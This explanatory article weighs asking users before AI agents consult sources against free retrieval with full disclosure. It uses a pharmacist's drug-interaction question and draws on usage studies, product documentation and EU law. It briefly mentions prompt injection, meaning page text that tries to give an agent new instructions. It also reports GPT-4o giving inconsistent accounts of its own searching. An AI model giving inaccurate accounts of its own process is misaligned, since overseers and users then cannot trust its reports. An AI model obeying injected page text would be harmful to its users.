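# Human confirmation and source disclosure when AI agents search the web and preprints

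## How an AI agent draws on outside sources, and where a person can step in

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps, such as web searches, to complete a user's task. To answer a factual question, an agent often fetches text from outside the model, which is called retrieval, and works from that text as it writes. The text comes from a knowledge base, which can be a curated database, the open web, or a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review or without it. Much of what an agent finds in these sources is unreviewed (loosely called "unmoderated"), meaning that nobody independent checked the claims before they went public.

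There are four main proposals for managing how an agent uses outside sources. The agent could ask the user before it consults or relies on a source. It could search freely and then disclose everything it searched, read and used. A developer or an employer could confine it to vetted sources. Or they could leave the choice of sources to the model. Which policy works best depends on how often the sources are wrong, how often models repeat the errors, and how often people notice, all of which researchers can at least partly measure.

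People relied on claims they had not checked long before AI. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. An AI agent adds another intermediary between those experts and the reader. Readers who used to choose among several sources now get one text that blends them, and have to work backwards to recover each claim's provenance (who published it, where, when and after what checks).

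### From a question to an answer

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacist asks an agent whether two drugs interact. The agent runs 4 searches with 10 results each, opens 12 pages and cites 5, including a regulator's page, a journal review, a preprint and a blog. The blog's author wrongly states that the two drugs are safe together at ordinary doses.

The numbers are ordinary ones. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations that 613 users of four chatbots had donated. For the exchanges that involved a web search, they report these averages:

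| Platform | Queries per prompt | Results per query | Results per prompt | Pages cited per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9.2 | 16.6 | 3.5 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 9.0 | 40.7 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5.5 | 14.4 | 4.9 |

The agent first has to decide whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's model Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge. A question about a drug interaction could fit either description, depending on how long pharmacologists have known about the interaction. Models also differ a lot in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched in response to 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 825. If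 the pharmacist's agent doesn't search, its answer comes from training alone, and rules about outside sources don't apply to it.

If the agent does search, it condenses the conversation into a short query, usually of fewer than 10 to 15 terms. A search engine returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a short excerpt from the page). The agent can then refine the query and search again. In the donated conversations, a growing share of the terms in later queries came from earlier results, so a misleading snippet can influence the next search as well as the answer.

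Next the agent opens some of the pages. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces browsing to three operations: search, which returns the list; open, which fetches a page's full text; and find, which locates an exact phrase in the open page. OpenAI's developer documentation describes the same three actions in the record of each web search. Li and colleagues gave one model a set of hard questions and varied only its tools. It answered 43.86% correctly with search alone, 56.39% with search and open, and 62.17% with all three.

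The fetched text then goes into the model's context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account as it writes. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, an average web page takes up about 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the PDF of a research paper about 125,000. Many systems therefore shorten what they fetch. The browsing tool in *DeepPlanner* (2025), a project on training research agents, reads a page segment by segment, stores a summary of whatever bears on the query, and decides after each segment whether to continue. So the model that writes the pharmacist's answer may have only a summary of the journal review, and that summary can leave out a caveat about dose.

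Finally the model writes the answer, mixing the retrieved text with what it learned in training, and attaches citations.

### Why agents retrieve, and what they retrieve from

Retrieval can give an agent information published after its model's training ended, such as a warning that a regulator added last month about the pharmacist's two drugs. It also gives the user something to check. A claim drawn from training comes without a source address, whereas Anthropic's search tool returns the page's title, its address and up to 150 characters of the passage with each citation. The pharmacist can then check for citation support, meaning whether the cited page states what the answer attributes to it.

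Search seems to improve accuracy, though not for every model. Amani and colleagues took the prompts for which each model had chosen to search, ran them again with search switched off, and had a judge model score the factuality of both answers on a scale up to 5. Search raised the score of GPT-5.3-chat from 2.81 to 3.50, of Grok-4.3 from 3.30 to 3.81 and of DeepSeek-v4-flash from 2.50 to 3.13. The score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29. Claude also searched far more often than GPT did, so its sample probably includes many questions on which search had little to add. The three gains look real, but the small loss is harder to interpret, partly because human raters came within one point of the judge only 67–77% of the time.

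The agent follows the same steps whatever collection it searches, but collections differ in who decides what they may contain, and when. Editors decide what goes into a curated database before anyone sends a query. A developer can approximate this on the web with a list of permitted sites. In a sample request about the diabetes drug semaglutide, OpenAI allows results from PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies, the CDC and the FDA, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. With such a list, the developer vets publishers rather than individual pages, so a permitted site can still carry a wrong page.

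Anyone can publish on the open web. The search engine's ranking is the only filter, and it varies by platform. In the donated conversations, Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's, so two pharmacists asking the same question on different platforms may get answers based on quite different sources.

Screeners at a preprint server check a submission's scope and form and look for obvious problems, but this does not establish that the findings are right. A preprint has an abstract, a methods section and a reference list, as a journal article does, and the two can be hard to tell apart in a list of ten snippets.

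### Four points at which a person can step in

Before the search begins, a person can approve or change the plan. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a mode in which the user can pick the sites to search, then reviews and edits a proposed research plan before the work starts. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes a similar sequence, with one button to edit the plan and another to start. This is also the only point at which the pharmacist can keep words from the conversation, which may include details about a patient, from going to an outside search engine. But nobody knows yet which pages the search will find, so the pharmacist might approve a plan to "check official guidance and recent literature" without knowing that the results will include a blog.

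**Before the agent opens a page**, the person can judge it by its title, address and snippet, so the pharmacist could reject the blog by name. In the invented case, the agent would have to ask 12 questions to produce one answer. Google advertises that its research agent can browse up to hundreds of websites, and asking about each page at that scale is impractical, so a standing rule, such as a list of permitted sites, has to replace individual approvals. Also, in the basic version of Anthropic's tool, every search result goes into the context window, so a false sentence in a snippet has already reached the model by the time anyone declines the page.

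**Before using a page's claims**, an agent could stop to report that the only source for "safe at ordinary doses" is a blog and ask whether to rely on it. This is a much better question than the earlier ones because the person sees the claim and its source together, and the agent need only ask about claims that decide the answer. However, the agent has to correctly identify those claims and what they rest on. OpenAI offers a rougher version that works if users are watching. They can follow the research as it runs, interrupt it and change which sources it may access.

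After the answer arrives, the pharmacist can follow the citations. Finished reports from OpenAI's tool also include a section on the sources used and a history of the agent's activity. But the finished text can make it hard to see how little material it is based on. According to a Popular Science guide for general readers, a classic search shows at once when there is hardly anything online about a question, while a chatbot tends to put together an answer anyway.

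People often confuse confirmation, verification and disclosure, all of which can happen at these points. A confirmation is the user's explicit yes or no, which the agent requests before it consults or relies on a source. Verification means checking that the source is sound and that it supports what the answer claims. Disclosure means telling the user what the agent searched, read and used. If the pharmacist clicks "yes" when the agent asks to open the blog, that is a confirmation, but it doesn't correct the blog's errors. If the agent lists all 12 pages, that is disclosure. The list makes verification possible, but verification starts only when someone opens the regulator's page and compares it with the answer.

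An answer's citations may not show every source the agent consulted. OpenAI distinguishes the citations in the text, which show only the most relevant references, from a separate and often longer list of every address the model consulted. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers were supported by pages that the search had returned but not by any page the answer cited. Some of those claims may have come from training and happened to match a page, so the figures may overstate how much the answers relied on uncited pages. Even so, the pharmacist could check all five citations carefully and never see the page that an important claim was based on.

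### The chain from a false page to a misled user

For the blog's error to do harm, three things have to happen. The false claim has to reach the agent. The agent has to adopt it, which means repeating it as true or recommending what it promotes. And the pharmacist has to miss it. In symbols:

$$P(\text{user misled}) = P(\text{false claim retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{not caught} \mid \text{adopted})$$

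The vertical bar means "given that". The equation is the multiplication rule for probabilities, and it holds exactly if "misled" means that all three events occurred. If the factors were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, to use made-up numbers, the product would be 0.096, or roughly one answer in ten. Halving any one factor halves the result, but a control that doesn't change the factor it targets has no effect, even if it should work in theory.

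The first factor grows with the number of pages. If each page independently has a chance *p* of carrying a false claim on the question, the chance that at least one of *n* pages does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, this is 14% for 3 pages and 46% for the pharmacist's 12. Real pages contain claims copied from one another, so errors cluster and the chance rises more slowly. But an agent that reads more pages will still meet more errors, and the other two factors then have to compensate.

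Li and colleagues split the process up in this way to measure success, which showed where failures occurred better than a single accuracy score would have. They used questions for which they knew which documents held the answer. The agent was right 61.84% of the time when such a document appeared in its search results, and 86.72% of the time when it opened one. The second figure partly reflects easier questions, since an agent that is already on the right track is more likely to open the right page.

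Each control aims at a particular part of the chain:

| Control | When it acts | Factor it should lower |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the user about a search or a page | Before the search, or before the agent opens the page | False claim retrieved |
| Asking the user about a specific claim | Before the agent uses the claim | Adopted, given retrieved |
| Vetted sources only | Before the search | False claim retrieved |
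| Full disclosure | After the answer | Not caught, given adopted |
| Leaving the choice to the model | While the agent picks pages and writes | False claim retrieved; adopted, given retrieved |

Even in the case described in the last row, the model usually has some guidance. Most models tested in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of search agents, had standing instructions to prefer reputable institutions, peer-reviewed research, official documentation and high-quality journalism. How well models weigh sources in practice has to be measured.

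A control can also make a factor worse. If the pharmacist approved each page in advance, they may feel the checking is done and skip it at the end. The first factor then falls, but the third rises.

The chain leaves out two ways the pharmacist can be misled without any false page. The model can produce a false claim from its own training, or it can miss the regulator's warning. The equation also doesn't account for the value of true claims, which matters for any policy that restricts what an agent may read. When Li and colleagues removed the documents containing the answers, which they had added to a collection of 15 million, the share of runs that ended in a correct answer fell from 56.86% to 43.81%.

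## The case for asking the user before outside sources are used

The argument for asking first starts with who bears the consequences of a mistake. If the pharmacist's agent relies on the blog and the answer is wrong, the patient may be harmed and the pharmacist is responsible, while the company that built the agent usually loses very little. Asking for confirmation lets the person who carries the risk refuse the source while refusing can still change the outcome.

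The pharmacist also knows what the answer is for, while the agent can judge this only from the conversation. The same question could come from a student revising for an exam or from a pharmacist with a 78-year-old patient waiting at the counter. The student can safely read any source, but the pharmacist might accept only the regulator's page on the dose and still want the preprint as background. A developer who sets one rule for every user can't allow for these differences, and a model has to guess at them.

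Asking first also lets the user stop an unreliable source from shaping later searches. Agents take terms for later queries from earlier results, so if the blog's phrase "safe at ordinary doses" gets into the second query, the search engine will tend to return pages that agree with the blog. The pharmacist could end up with three pages that look like independent support. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) describes a similar problem in a model's reasoning, where one false premise near the start spoils every later step even if the logic is sound. Refusing the blog at the outset takes one click, whereas removing its influence afterwards means working out which later searches it affected, which is hard to do from a finished answer.

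### What a query gives away

Asking first also protects privacy. A query that names two drugs is harmless, but one that adds the patient's age, a rare condition and a small town could identify the patient to the company that runs the search engine. The pharmacist needs to be asked before the search because they can't take back a query once it is sent, although they can still correct a wrong answer.

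The privacy argument is in one respect stronger than the accuracy argument. Before the search, the pharmacist can see the exact query that would be sent, which is nearly everything they need to decide whether to send it, but they can't see whether the pages it returns will be right. So asking about the query could be worthwhile even if asking about sources achieved nothing.

The risk is greater when an agent can read private files and search the public web in the same task. OpenAI's deep research tool can automatically use connected apps, including document stores such as Google Drive and SharePoint, if their permissions allow it. Although the tool has read-only access to these apps, it could still compromise privacy by including a detail from a private file in a web query.

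### What researchers propose for scientific agents

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) argued in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* that developers of scientific agents should put safety measures ahead of greater independence. They kept that position in the journal version, *Risks of AI scientists* (2025). The "AI scientists" are agents with specialised tools, such as biological databases, chemistry software or laboratory robots.

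Both versions include a short passage warning that agents may use, or train on, outdated or unreliable scientific information and then spread incorrect or harmful knowledge. The example given is plagiarism, fabrication and false results, which are mostly faults in what a model writes rather than what it reads. The passage gives no estimate of how often bad sources cause errors, and its wording barely changed between the preprint and the journal version.

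The remedy that Tang and colleagues propose has three parts:

- Human regulation covers the people involved. Users and developers would need training and a licence, auditors would review usage logs, and institutional committees would assess the risks of autonomous research, much as ethics boards assess clinical studies.
- Agent alignment covers the model. Experts would give feedback on whole sequences of actions, because steps that are harmless one at a time can be dangerous together.
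- Agent regulation covers the tools. Developers would limit what an agent can do with them and check how it interprets the results that come back from its surroundings.

This scheme doesn't require an agent to ask before each retrieval. Tang and colleagues come closest when they suggest, as a possible solution, that a committee of human experts approve each query to critical tools that could raise safety concerns. This differs from user confirmation because experts rather than the user give the approval, and because the tool's danger triggers it, whatever the quality of the source. They also suggest that experts validate an action when the agent has too little data to support it, which is closer to the pharmacist's situation.

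Tang and colleagues praise a limit in AutoGPT, an early agent program, that lets a coding agent read files but not write them. Reading is safe in that case, but it is how errors reach an agent that answers factual questions. Someone who wants confirmation before retrieval can cite the paper's general principle, that people should approve risky steps in advance, but has to argue separately that reading an unreviewed paper is a risky step. The paper is a perspective article, so it doesn't measure how well approval works, though Tang and colleagues concede that more thorough checks slow an agent down.

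Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, ties oversight to what an agent is allowed to do. An agent that picks from a set of approved clinical calculators needs much less supervision than one that writes orders or changes a treatment plan. A tool that summarises literature also needs relatively little. Ahn suggests citation checks and expert review for it, and reserves approval before execution for agents that run laboratory work.

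Some of the evidence in the review favours setting limits once over asking repeatedly. Goodell and colleagues, whose study Ahn describes, gave agents calculators built for specific clinical tasks. Wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for agents based on Llama models and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models. The improvement came from tools chosen in advance and didn't depend on a person approving each calculation.

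But Ahn also argues that checking the final output isn't enough, because the freedom that makes an agent fast also lets an error spread further before anyone notices. A study of a cancer-treatment agent by Ferber and colleagues, also in the review, illustrates what a reader of the final output could miss. On 20 fictional cases, raters judged 223 of 245 parts of the agent's responses clinically correct (91%) and 6 potentially harmful. The agent made 56 of the 64 tool calls it needed correctly, but only 194 of its 257 citations (75.5%) matched the claims they accompanied. A doctor who saw mostly correct advice would have had little reason to suspect that about a quarter of the citations didn't match. This supports inspecting an agent's work partway through more than it supports approving each source before the agent opens it.

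### What current products ask

The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside tools and data. If the pharmacist's agent uses it to search a preprint server, the search is a tool call and the protocol's consent principles apply. These principles look strict, because they require an application to get the user's explicit consent before it exposes the user's data to an outside server, and again before it invokes any tool.

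The consent principles are less binding than they look because they are written in lower case, and under the specification's conventions, words such as "must" have their defined, binding sense only in capitals. The capitalized wording is only that developers "SHOULD" build consent into their applications, and according to the specification, the protocol can't enforce the principles. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) similarly recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show users what they are about to send, to prevent accidental or malicious leaks. It doesn't mandate any particular way of involving the user.

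The principles also concern tools, and approving a tool gives the user only very coarse control over sources. A pharmacist who consents to "web search" approves a search engine that can return both the regulator's page and the blog. The principles don't specify whether one consent covers every later call, so an application could ask only once, when the user connects the tool.

Browsing agents ask about something narrower. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, a user of the company's browser extension can choose among three modes:

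| Mode | What happens before an action |
|---|---|
| Manually approve | In the older side panel, the user approves a plan that lists the websites. In the newer one, the user approves each action, once or for the whole site. |
| Automatically approve | The model reviews each action for safety, blocks what it judges unsafe and sometimes asks. This is the default in the newer side panel. |
| Skip all approvals | The agent doesn't pause, and nothing checks its actions automatically. |

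The automatic review checks for problems such as data leaks and prompt injection (text in a page meant to give the agent new instructions). Anthropic doesn't present it as a check on whether a page is accurate, and a blog with a sincere mistake about two drugs has neither problem. In every mode, the extension needs the user's explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information into a website. It also asks before a download, even if the user has chosen to always allow the site. So if the extension works as described, it would ask before typing the patient's details into a form, but in the default mode it could well read the blog without asking. These priorities seem reasonable for a browser, which can leak data or change an account, but the user still has to check accuracy.

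Users control research agents mainly through the plan and the choice of sites. When a user lists sites in OpenAI's tool, the agent searches only those sites if a switch is off. Turning the switch on lets the agent search the rest of the web too, with more weight on the listed sites, so a pharmacist who wants only official guidance has to leave it off. OpenAI's list of controls doesn't include approving individual queries.

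Plan review is optional for developers who build on Google's research agent. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes a feature called collaborative planning, which makes the agent return a proposed plan and wait. The pharmacist therefore sees a plan only if the developer switched the feature on.

European Union law adds little to these voluntary measures. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 25, 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and in some cases gives that person a right to human intervention. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them, but that duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in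 force since July 27, 2026 moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Article 50 of the Act, which started to apply on August 2, 2026, requires providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. None of these articles requires an agent to ask before it retrieves a page or to name the pages it used.

### What a useful request contains

Suppose the pharmacist's patient is 78 and the agent has found a preprint on older patients. A bare "Allow access to this site?" gives the pharmacist nothing to decide on. A better request would name the source and its review status, explain why the agent needs it, list what leaves the user's machine, and describe what will happen after a refusal:

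> Do you want to open the preprint "Combined use of drug A and drug B in adults over 75", posted in March 2026? The server screened it for scope and form, but there is no record of peer review, and a search found no journal version. Your patient is 78, and the regulator's page and the journal review don't cover patients over 75. If you agree, the preprint server will receive a request for this paper, but not your question or any patient details. If you decline, the answer will use the regulator's page and the journal review, and will state that neither covers this age group.

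The title and date let the pharmacist look the paper up without the agent's help. The application should take the review status from the server's record, because a model that has seen only an abstract may mistake a preprint for a journal article. Even then, a paper marked "found no journal version" may have one that the search didn't find.

The application should also fill in the third part from the actual outgoing request, not from the model's or the website's description of it. The Model Context Protocol similarly requires applications to treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the pharmacist's conversation has already reached that company, so the third part can only cover who else will receive something.

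Only the reason depends heavily on the model's judgment, so it is the part most likely to be wrong. But a pharmacist can check it quickly, since they may well know what the regulator's page covers.

The last part is easy to leave out, but omitting it pushes people towards yes, because most people in a hurry will accept if declining seems to mean getting no answer. The pharmacist needs to know that a refusal still leads to an answer, and what that answer will be missing.

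The Model Context Protocol already provides a way to ask the user. A server can respond to a tool call with a request for more input. The application then shows the request to the user and repeats the call with the reply. A preprint server could use this to require a yes or no from the user before it delivers a paper.

### Why the agent has to ask twice

However well a developer writes this request, the pharmacist must answer it before anyone has read the preprint, and so can judge only what kind of source it is. The request would be the same for a careful preprint and for one with a misplaced decimal point in the dose.

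A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the chance that the source is wrong on the point at issue. Relying on a wrong source costs *L* on average, relying on a sound one is worth *B*, and the interruption costs *c*. The user refuses a wrong source with probability *r* and a sound one with probability *w*. Compared with going ahead without asking, the gain from asking is

$$G = q\,r\,L - (1-q)\,w\,B - c$$

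The first term is the harm the user prevents, and the second is the value of the sound sources the user refuses. With the made-up values *q* = 0.1, *L* = 100, *B* = 5 and *c* = 0.5, asking a user who can usually tell wrong preprints from sound ones (*r* = 0.8, *w* = 0.1) gains 7.05. A user who sees only the word "preprint" can't tell them apart, so *r* and *w* are equal. With both at 0.5, the gain drops to 2.25. Refusing every preprint without asking would gain 5.5.

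That last comparison doesn't depend on the numbers. When *r* equals *w*, the formula becomes

$$G = r\,[\,qL - (1-q)B\,] - c$$

The user does best to refuse every source of that kind if the bracket is positive, and to accept them all if it is negative. In both cases a standing rule works at least as well as asking and avoids interrupting the user. In practice a pharmacist can learn something from a title and a list of authors, so *r* will be somewhat higher than *w*, but perhaps not by much.

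Even so, the first request is useful, because the pharmacist knows the stakes, *L*, better than the developer does and has to decide about privacy. But it may be better to ask about kinds of source once per task instead of once per page. The pharmacist could tell the agent to use official guidance and journals, treat preprints as background and ignore blogs. This would replace twelve decisions with one, which matters because people who face many requests may start to approve them by habit. Any query that contains patient details would still need its own approval.

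To check a claim, the agent has to ask again after reading. A second request might look like this:

> The preprint reports that the average blood level of drug A doubled in 14 patients over 75 who also took drug B. I found no other source that covers this age group, so the advice on dose would rest on this finding alone. Should I use it with a warning or leave it out, or would you like to read the passage first?

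The pharmacist can now judge that fourteen patients is a small group, and may know whether a doubled level of this drug is dangerous. The application should offer the original passage as well as the model's summary. Sharpton and colleagues point out that search tools change what has to be verified but don't remove the need to verify, since a model can still misread a source it has retrieved.

The same paper offers a way to decide which claims warrant a second request. Sharpton and colleagues base the amount of checking on three things: whether anyone can verify the output independently, whether the user has the expertise to spot an error, and how much harm an error would do. They recommend spot checks for low-stakes output within the user's field and systematic checks when the stakes are high. In the formula, low stakes mean a small *L*. If *L* is 10 instead of 100, even the user who can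 usually tell good from bad loses 0.15 by being asked, so the agent should proceed without asking.

The user's expertise determines how far apart *r* and *w* are. The pharmacist can probably judge the finding about blood levels, but a patient who asked the same agent the same question probably couldn't, even with the passage in front of them. Sharpton and colleagues call for external validation of any output outside the user's field, however reasonable it seems. The patient's version of the second request should therefore suggest asking a pharmacist, because a yes from the patient would add almost nothing.

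The second request also has weaknesses. The agent's confidence is a poor guide to which claims it should ask about, and Sharpton and colleagues warn that even explicit confidence labels can be wrong. A developer could use triggers that rely less on the model's confidence, such as any statement about a dose that is based on a single unreviewed source. The paper's warning signs include precise statistics with no clear origin and results that fit the user's expectations perfectly.

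By the time of the second request, the preprint's text is also in the model's context window. If the pharmacist decides to leave the finding out, the agent can delete the sentence, but the preprint may still have influenced the rest of the draft or later searches. It is safer to return to the point before the agent opened the paper and rewrite the answer without it, though this takes extra time and computation.

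## The case for free retrieval with full disclosure of sources

People hand a task to an agent so that they can do something else, but each request for confirmation halts the work until they come back. A pharmacist who has to answer two requests for every doubtful source may soon wonder why they are using an agent. The alternative is to let the agent search and read freely, provided the software keeps a complete record of what the agent did. The user can then check the claims that matter after the agent has answered, and so can anyone else later.

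The interruptions would add up quickly. Among the 310 ChatGPT users whose conversations Amani and colleagues analysed, there were 42,273 exchanges with a web search, or about 136 per person, with roughly three queries in each. Had ChatGPT asked for approval of every query, the average user would have faced more than 400 requests over the history they donated. (This assumes that the exchanges with logged queries, a little over a third of the total, are typical.)

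A user could approve some of these requests together with one click, because ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once. Claude sent one query at a time, so a user couldn't have approved the later ones in advance because they didn't exist yet. If the pharmacist is serving customers and takes ten minutes to notice each request, four searches in a row involve about 40 minutes of waiting.

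Asking first also makes poor use of the user's attention, because nobody knows yet which sources will matter. With the answer on the screen, the pharmacist can see that the advice depends on one sentence about dose. Suppose that a claim is wrong with probability *q*, that a check would catch the error with probability *d*, that relying on the error would cost *L*, and that the check costs *k*. The check is worth making when

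$$q\,d\,L > k$$

With the made-up values *q* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.8, checking a dose claim with *L* = 100 is worth 8, and checking a background claim with *L* = 10 is worth 0.8. If the effort of a check, *k*, is 2, the pharmacist should check the dose claim but not the background claim. A good record lowers *k*. If it shows the source's own words next to the claim and *k* falls to 0.5, the background claim becomes worth checking too.

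A record is also useful after the conversation ends. If the preprint's authors withdraw it in December, a hospital that stores its agents' records can search them for the preprint's address and find every answer that relied on it. A log of approvals would show only that the pharmacist let the agent open it.

### Two calls for an open record

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, assume that developers can't prevent every failure in AI agents. They therefore want agents to present claims in a form that people can prove wrong. On request, an agent should supply an audit trail with its evidence, the tools it used and its criteria for vetting sources. It should also state how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and what would invalidate its conclusion. They compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper.

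Marchal and colleagues extend the idea to agents that consult other agents. Software would log each query, its purpose and the agent that sent it in a format that nobody can alter afterwards. The reply would summarize its sources and how the answering agent weighted them. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine both logs. For human readers, they suggest visual markers, so that a statement drawn from peer-reviewed consensus looks different from one pieced together from blogs.

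They also acknowledge that readers may skip a long explanation, or trust an answer more simply because it comes with one, and that a model's written reasoning can be a justification composed after the fact. They would combine disclosure with "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections that people have vetted, so their paper supports open records but not unrestricted retrieval.

Omena, Tucci and Kishwar call for "observability" in *Before AI agents act for us*, a blog post on the site of King's Digital Lab at King's College London. They mean that outsiders should be able to follow how an AI search system finds and ranks its sources. From December 2024 to July 2025, they repeatedly gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same opening question and five follow-ups about how it searched. About 54.8% of the sources recurred from round to round. PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers, appeared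 only when the researchers demanded scientific authority in a prompt.

GPT-4o also described its own searches inconsistently. In some rounds it named Microsoft's Bing as its only search provider, and in others it described several. It attributed the ranking of results to Google's PageRank, to Bing and to itself. The test covered one model and a handful of prompts, so the percentages may be a poor guide to current systems. But the inconsistency points to a more general problem. A model's description of its own search is generated text, so a trustworthy record has to come from the software that sends the queries and fetches the pages.

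### The levels of disclosure

Disclosure can stop at several levels. Here is a full record for the pharmacist's question, with invented entries:

| Level | Entry | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a search took place | Yes, on October 7, 2026 | The answer doesn't come from training alone |
| Queries | "drug A drug B interaction"; "drug A drug B safe at ordinary doses"; "drug A drug B over 75"; "drug A drug B official warning" | The second query repeats the blog's wording, and no query identifies the patient |
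| Pages returned | 40 results, 31 different pages | What the agent could have read, including a poison centre's page that it skipped |
| Pages read | 12 opened, 3 of them only as summaries | The other 19 pages reached the model as snippets at most |
| Pages cited | Regulator's page, journal review, hospital leaflet, preprint, blog | Where to start checking |
| Passage behind each claim | For "safe at ordinary doses": the blog's third paragraph, word for word | Whether the source states what the answer attributes to it |
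| Review status | Official guidance; peer-reviewed; hospital-approved; screened only; unreviewed (in the order of the citations) | The dose claim depends on an unreviewed page |
| Date | September 2026; 2023; 2024; March 2026; 2021 (same order) | The blog is five years older than the regulator's latest warning |
| Conflicts between sources | The regulator advises a lower dose of drug A, while the blog calls ordinary doses safe | The sources disagree on the point that decides the answer |

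If the pharmacist saw only the five citations, including the regulator's page, they might assume that all five sources agree. The entries on conflicts and dates show within seconds that the sources don't all agree, and suggest why.

Software can log the searches, queries and pages automatically. The other entries are harder to produce, because a person or a model has to match each claim to a passage, look up whether a paper has been peer reviewed, and notice when two passages disagree. These entries would help the pharmacist most, but a model that fills them in can get them wrong.

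Few people would want to read the whole table for every question. Marchal and colleagues recommend interfaces that let users examine the evidence in more detail when they want to. The pharmacist might first see "Searched today; 12 pages read, 5 cited; sources disagree about the dose" and open the rest only if needed.

### Why a citation list is not full disclosure

Many chatbots already list citations, and it is easy to mistake the list for a complete record. Amani and colleagues measured what share of the addresses returned by a search ended up as citations. It ranged from 1.7% to 34.0% in the donated conversations, and from 10.6% to 40.0% when they gave several models the same prompts under controlled conditions. Their detailed figures, which differ slightly from these ranges, are as follows:

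| Company | Donated conversations | Controlled test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Anthropic | 19.9% | 39.7% |
| xAI (Grok) | 1.8% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek | 34.1% | not reported |

The large gap for Grok suggests that the product around a model can affect how much it cites, although the prompts and probably the model versions also differed.

An agent can reasonably cite only a few of the pages it retrieves, since most results for any query are useless and readers don't want 40 footnotes. The problem is that its answers can also draw on pages it doesn't cite.

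Those uncited pages weren't much worse than the cited ones. For ChatGPT, a judge model gave claims an average factuality score of 3.47 out of 5 when the citation directly after the claim supported it, and 3.33 when only an uncited search result did. Claims that none of the pages supported scored 2.84, and they made up upwards of 15–20% of all claims. Readers of a citation list can't tell these unsupported claims from claims that come from uncited pages, because neither has a footnote. A full record would let readers distinguish them, and marking the claims for which no source was found might be its most useful part.

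The list can also make an agent's reading look better than it was. Amani and colleagues looked up the websites in Tranco, which ranks sites by popularity, and found that cited sites ranked higher than the returned sites overall. They call the cited sites "more authoritative" in one place and "more popular" in another, but Tranco measures only popularity. Reddit is among the most visited sites in the world, while a small country's drug regulator gets little traffic. So the finding shows that agents tend to cite familiar sites, which may reassure readers whether or not the pages are accurate.

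### When the agent doesn't search

Even the first entry in the record, whether a search took place, can matter a lot. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes a test that the magazine *Wired* ran hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Wired* asked several chatbots about the capture, and ChatGPT denied that it had happened. *Wired* attributed this to the model's training data, which ended in September 2024.

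The Tow Center gave ChatGPT the same prompt on January 5, two days after the attack, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches. This inference is reasonable, but it is based on repeating one question, and two days of heavy news coverage may have affected whether ChatGPT searched. The companies don't disclose how their systems determine when to search.

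Amani and colleagues provide broader evidence on what determines whether a model searches. They swapped the standing instructions of three OpenAI models, using published reverse-engineered copies. Out of 1,000 prompts, o4-mini searched for 634 with its own instructions and 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 with its own instructions and 169 with those of o4-mini. The company's instructions therefore affect how often a model searches, but the model itself has a larger effect, and an ordinary user can't inspect either.

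In the donated ChatGPT conversations, questions about travel led to a search more often than questions about health. This may be sensible, since many health questions have stable answers. But a pharmacist who asks about a warning from last month could get an answer from a model whose training ended before it was issued, and that answer might read as confidently as an up-to-date one.

Perplexity's chatbot told *Wired* that sensational claims about Maduro's capture probably came from misinformation. It disclosed that its information was from late 2025, but only in the middle of a paragraph dismissing the question. A plain line at the top, such as "No web search; information may be out of date", would have given readers a better reason to doubt the denial.

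### VerifAI: testing each claim against its source

Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues built an open-source search engine for biomedical questions that fills in one of the harder entries, the match between claim and source. As Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026), in *VerifAI*, describe it, the system first searches about 25.5 million abstracts from PubMed. It ranks them by a weighted score:

$$\text{score} = 0.7 \times \text{keyword match} + 0.3 \times \text{similarity of meaning}$$

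Each part is scaled so that the best match gets 1. The top ten abstracts go to a small language model, which the developers trained to write an answer with a PubMed number after each claim.

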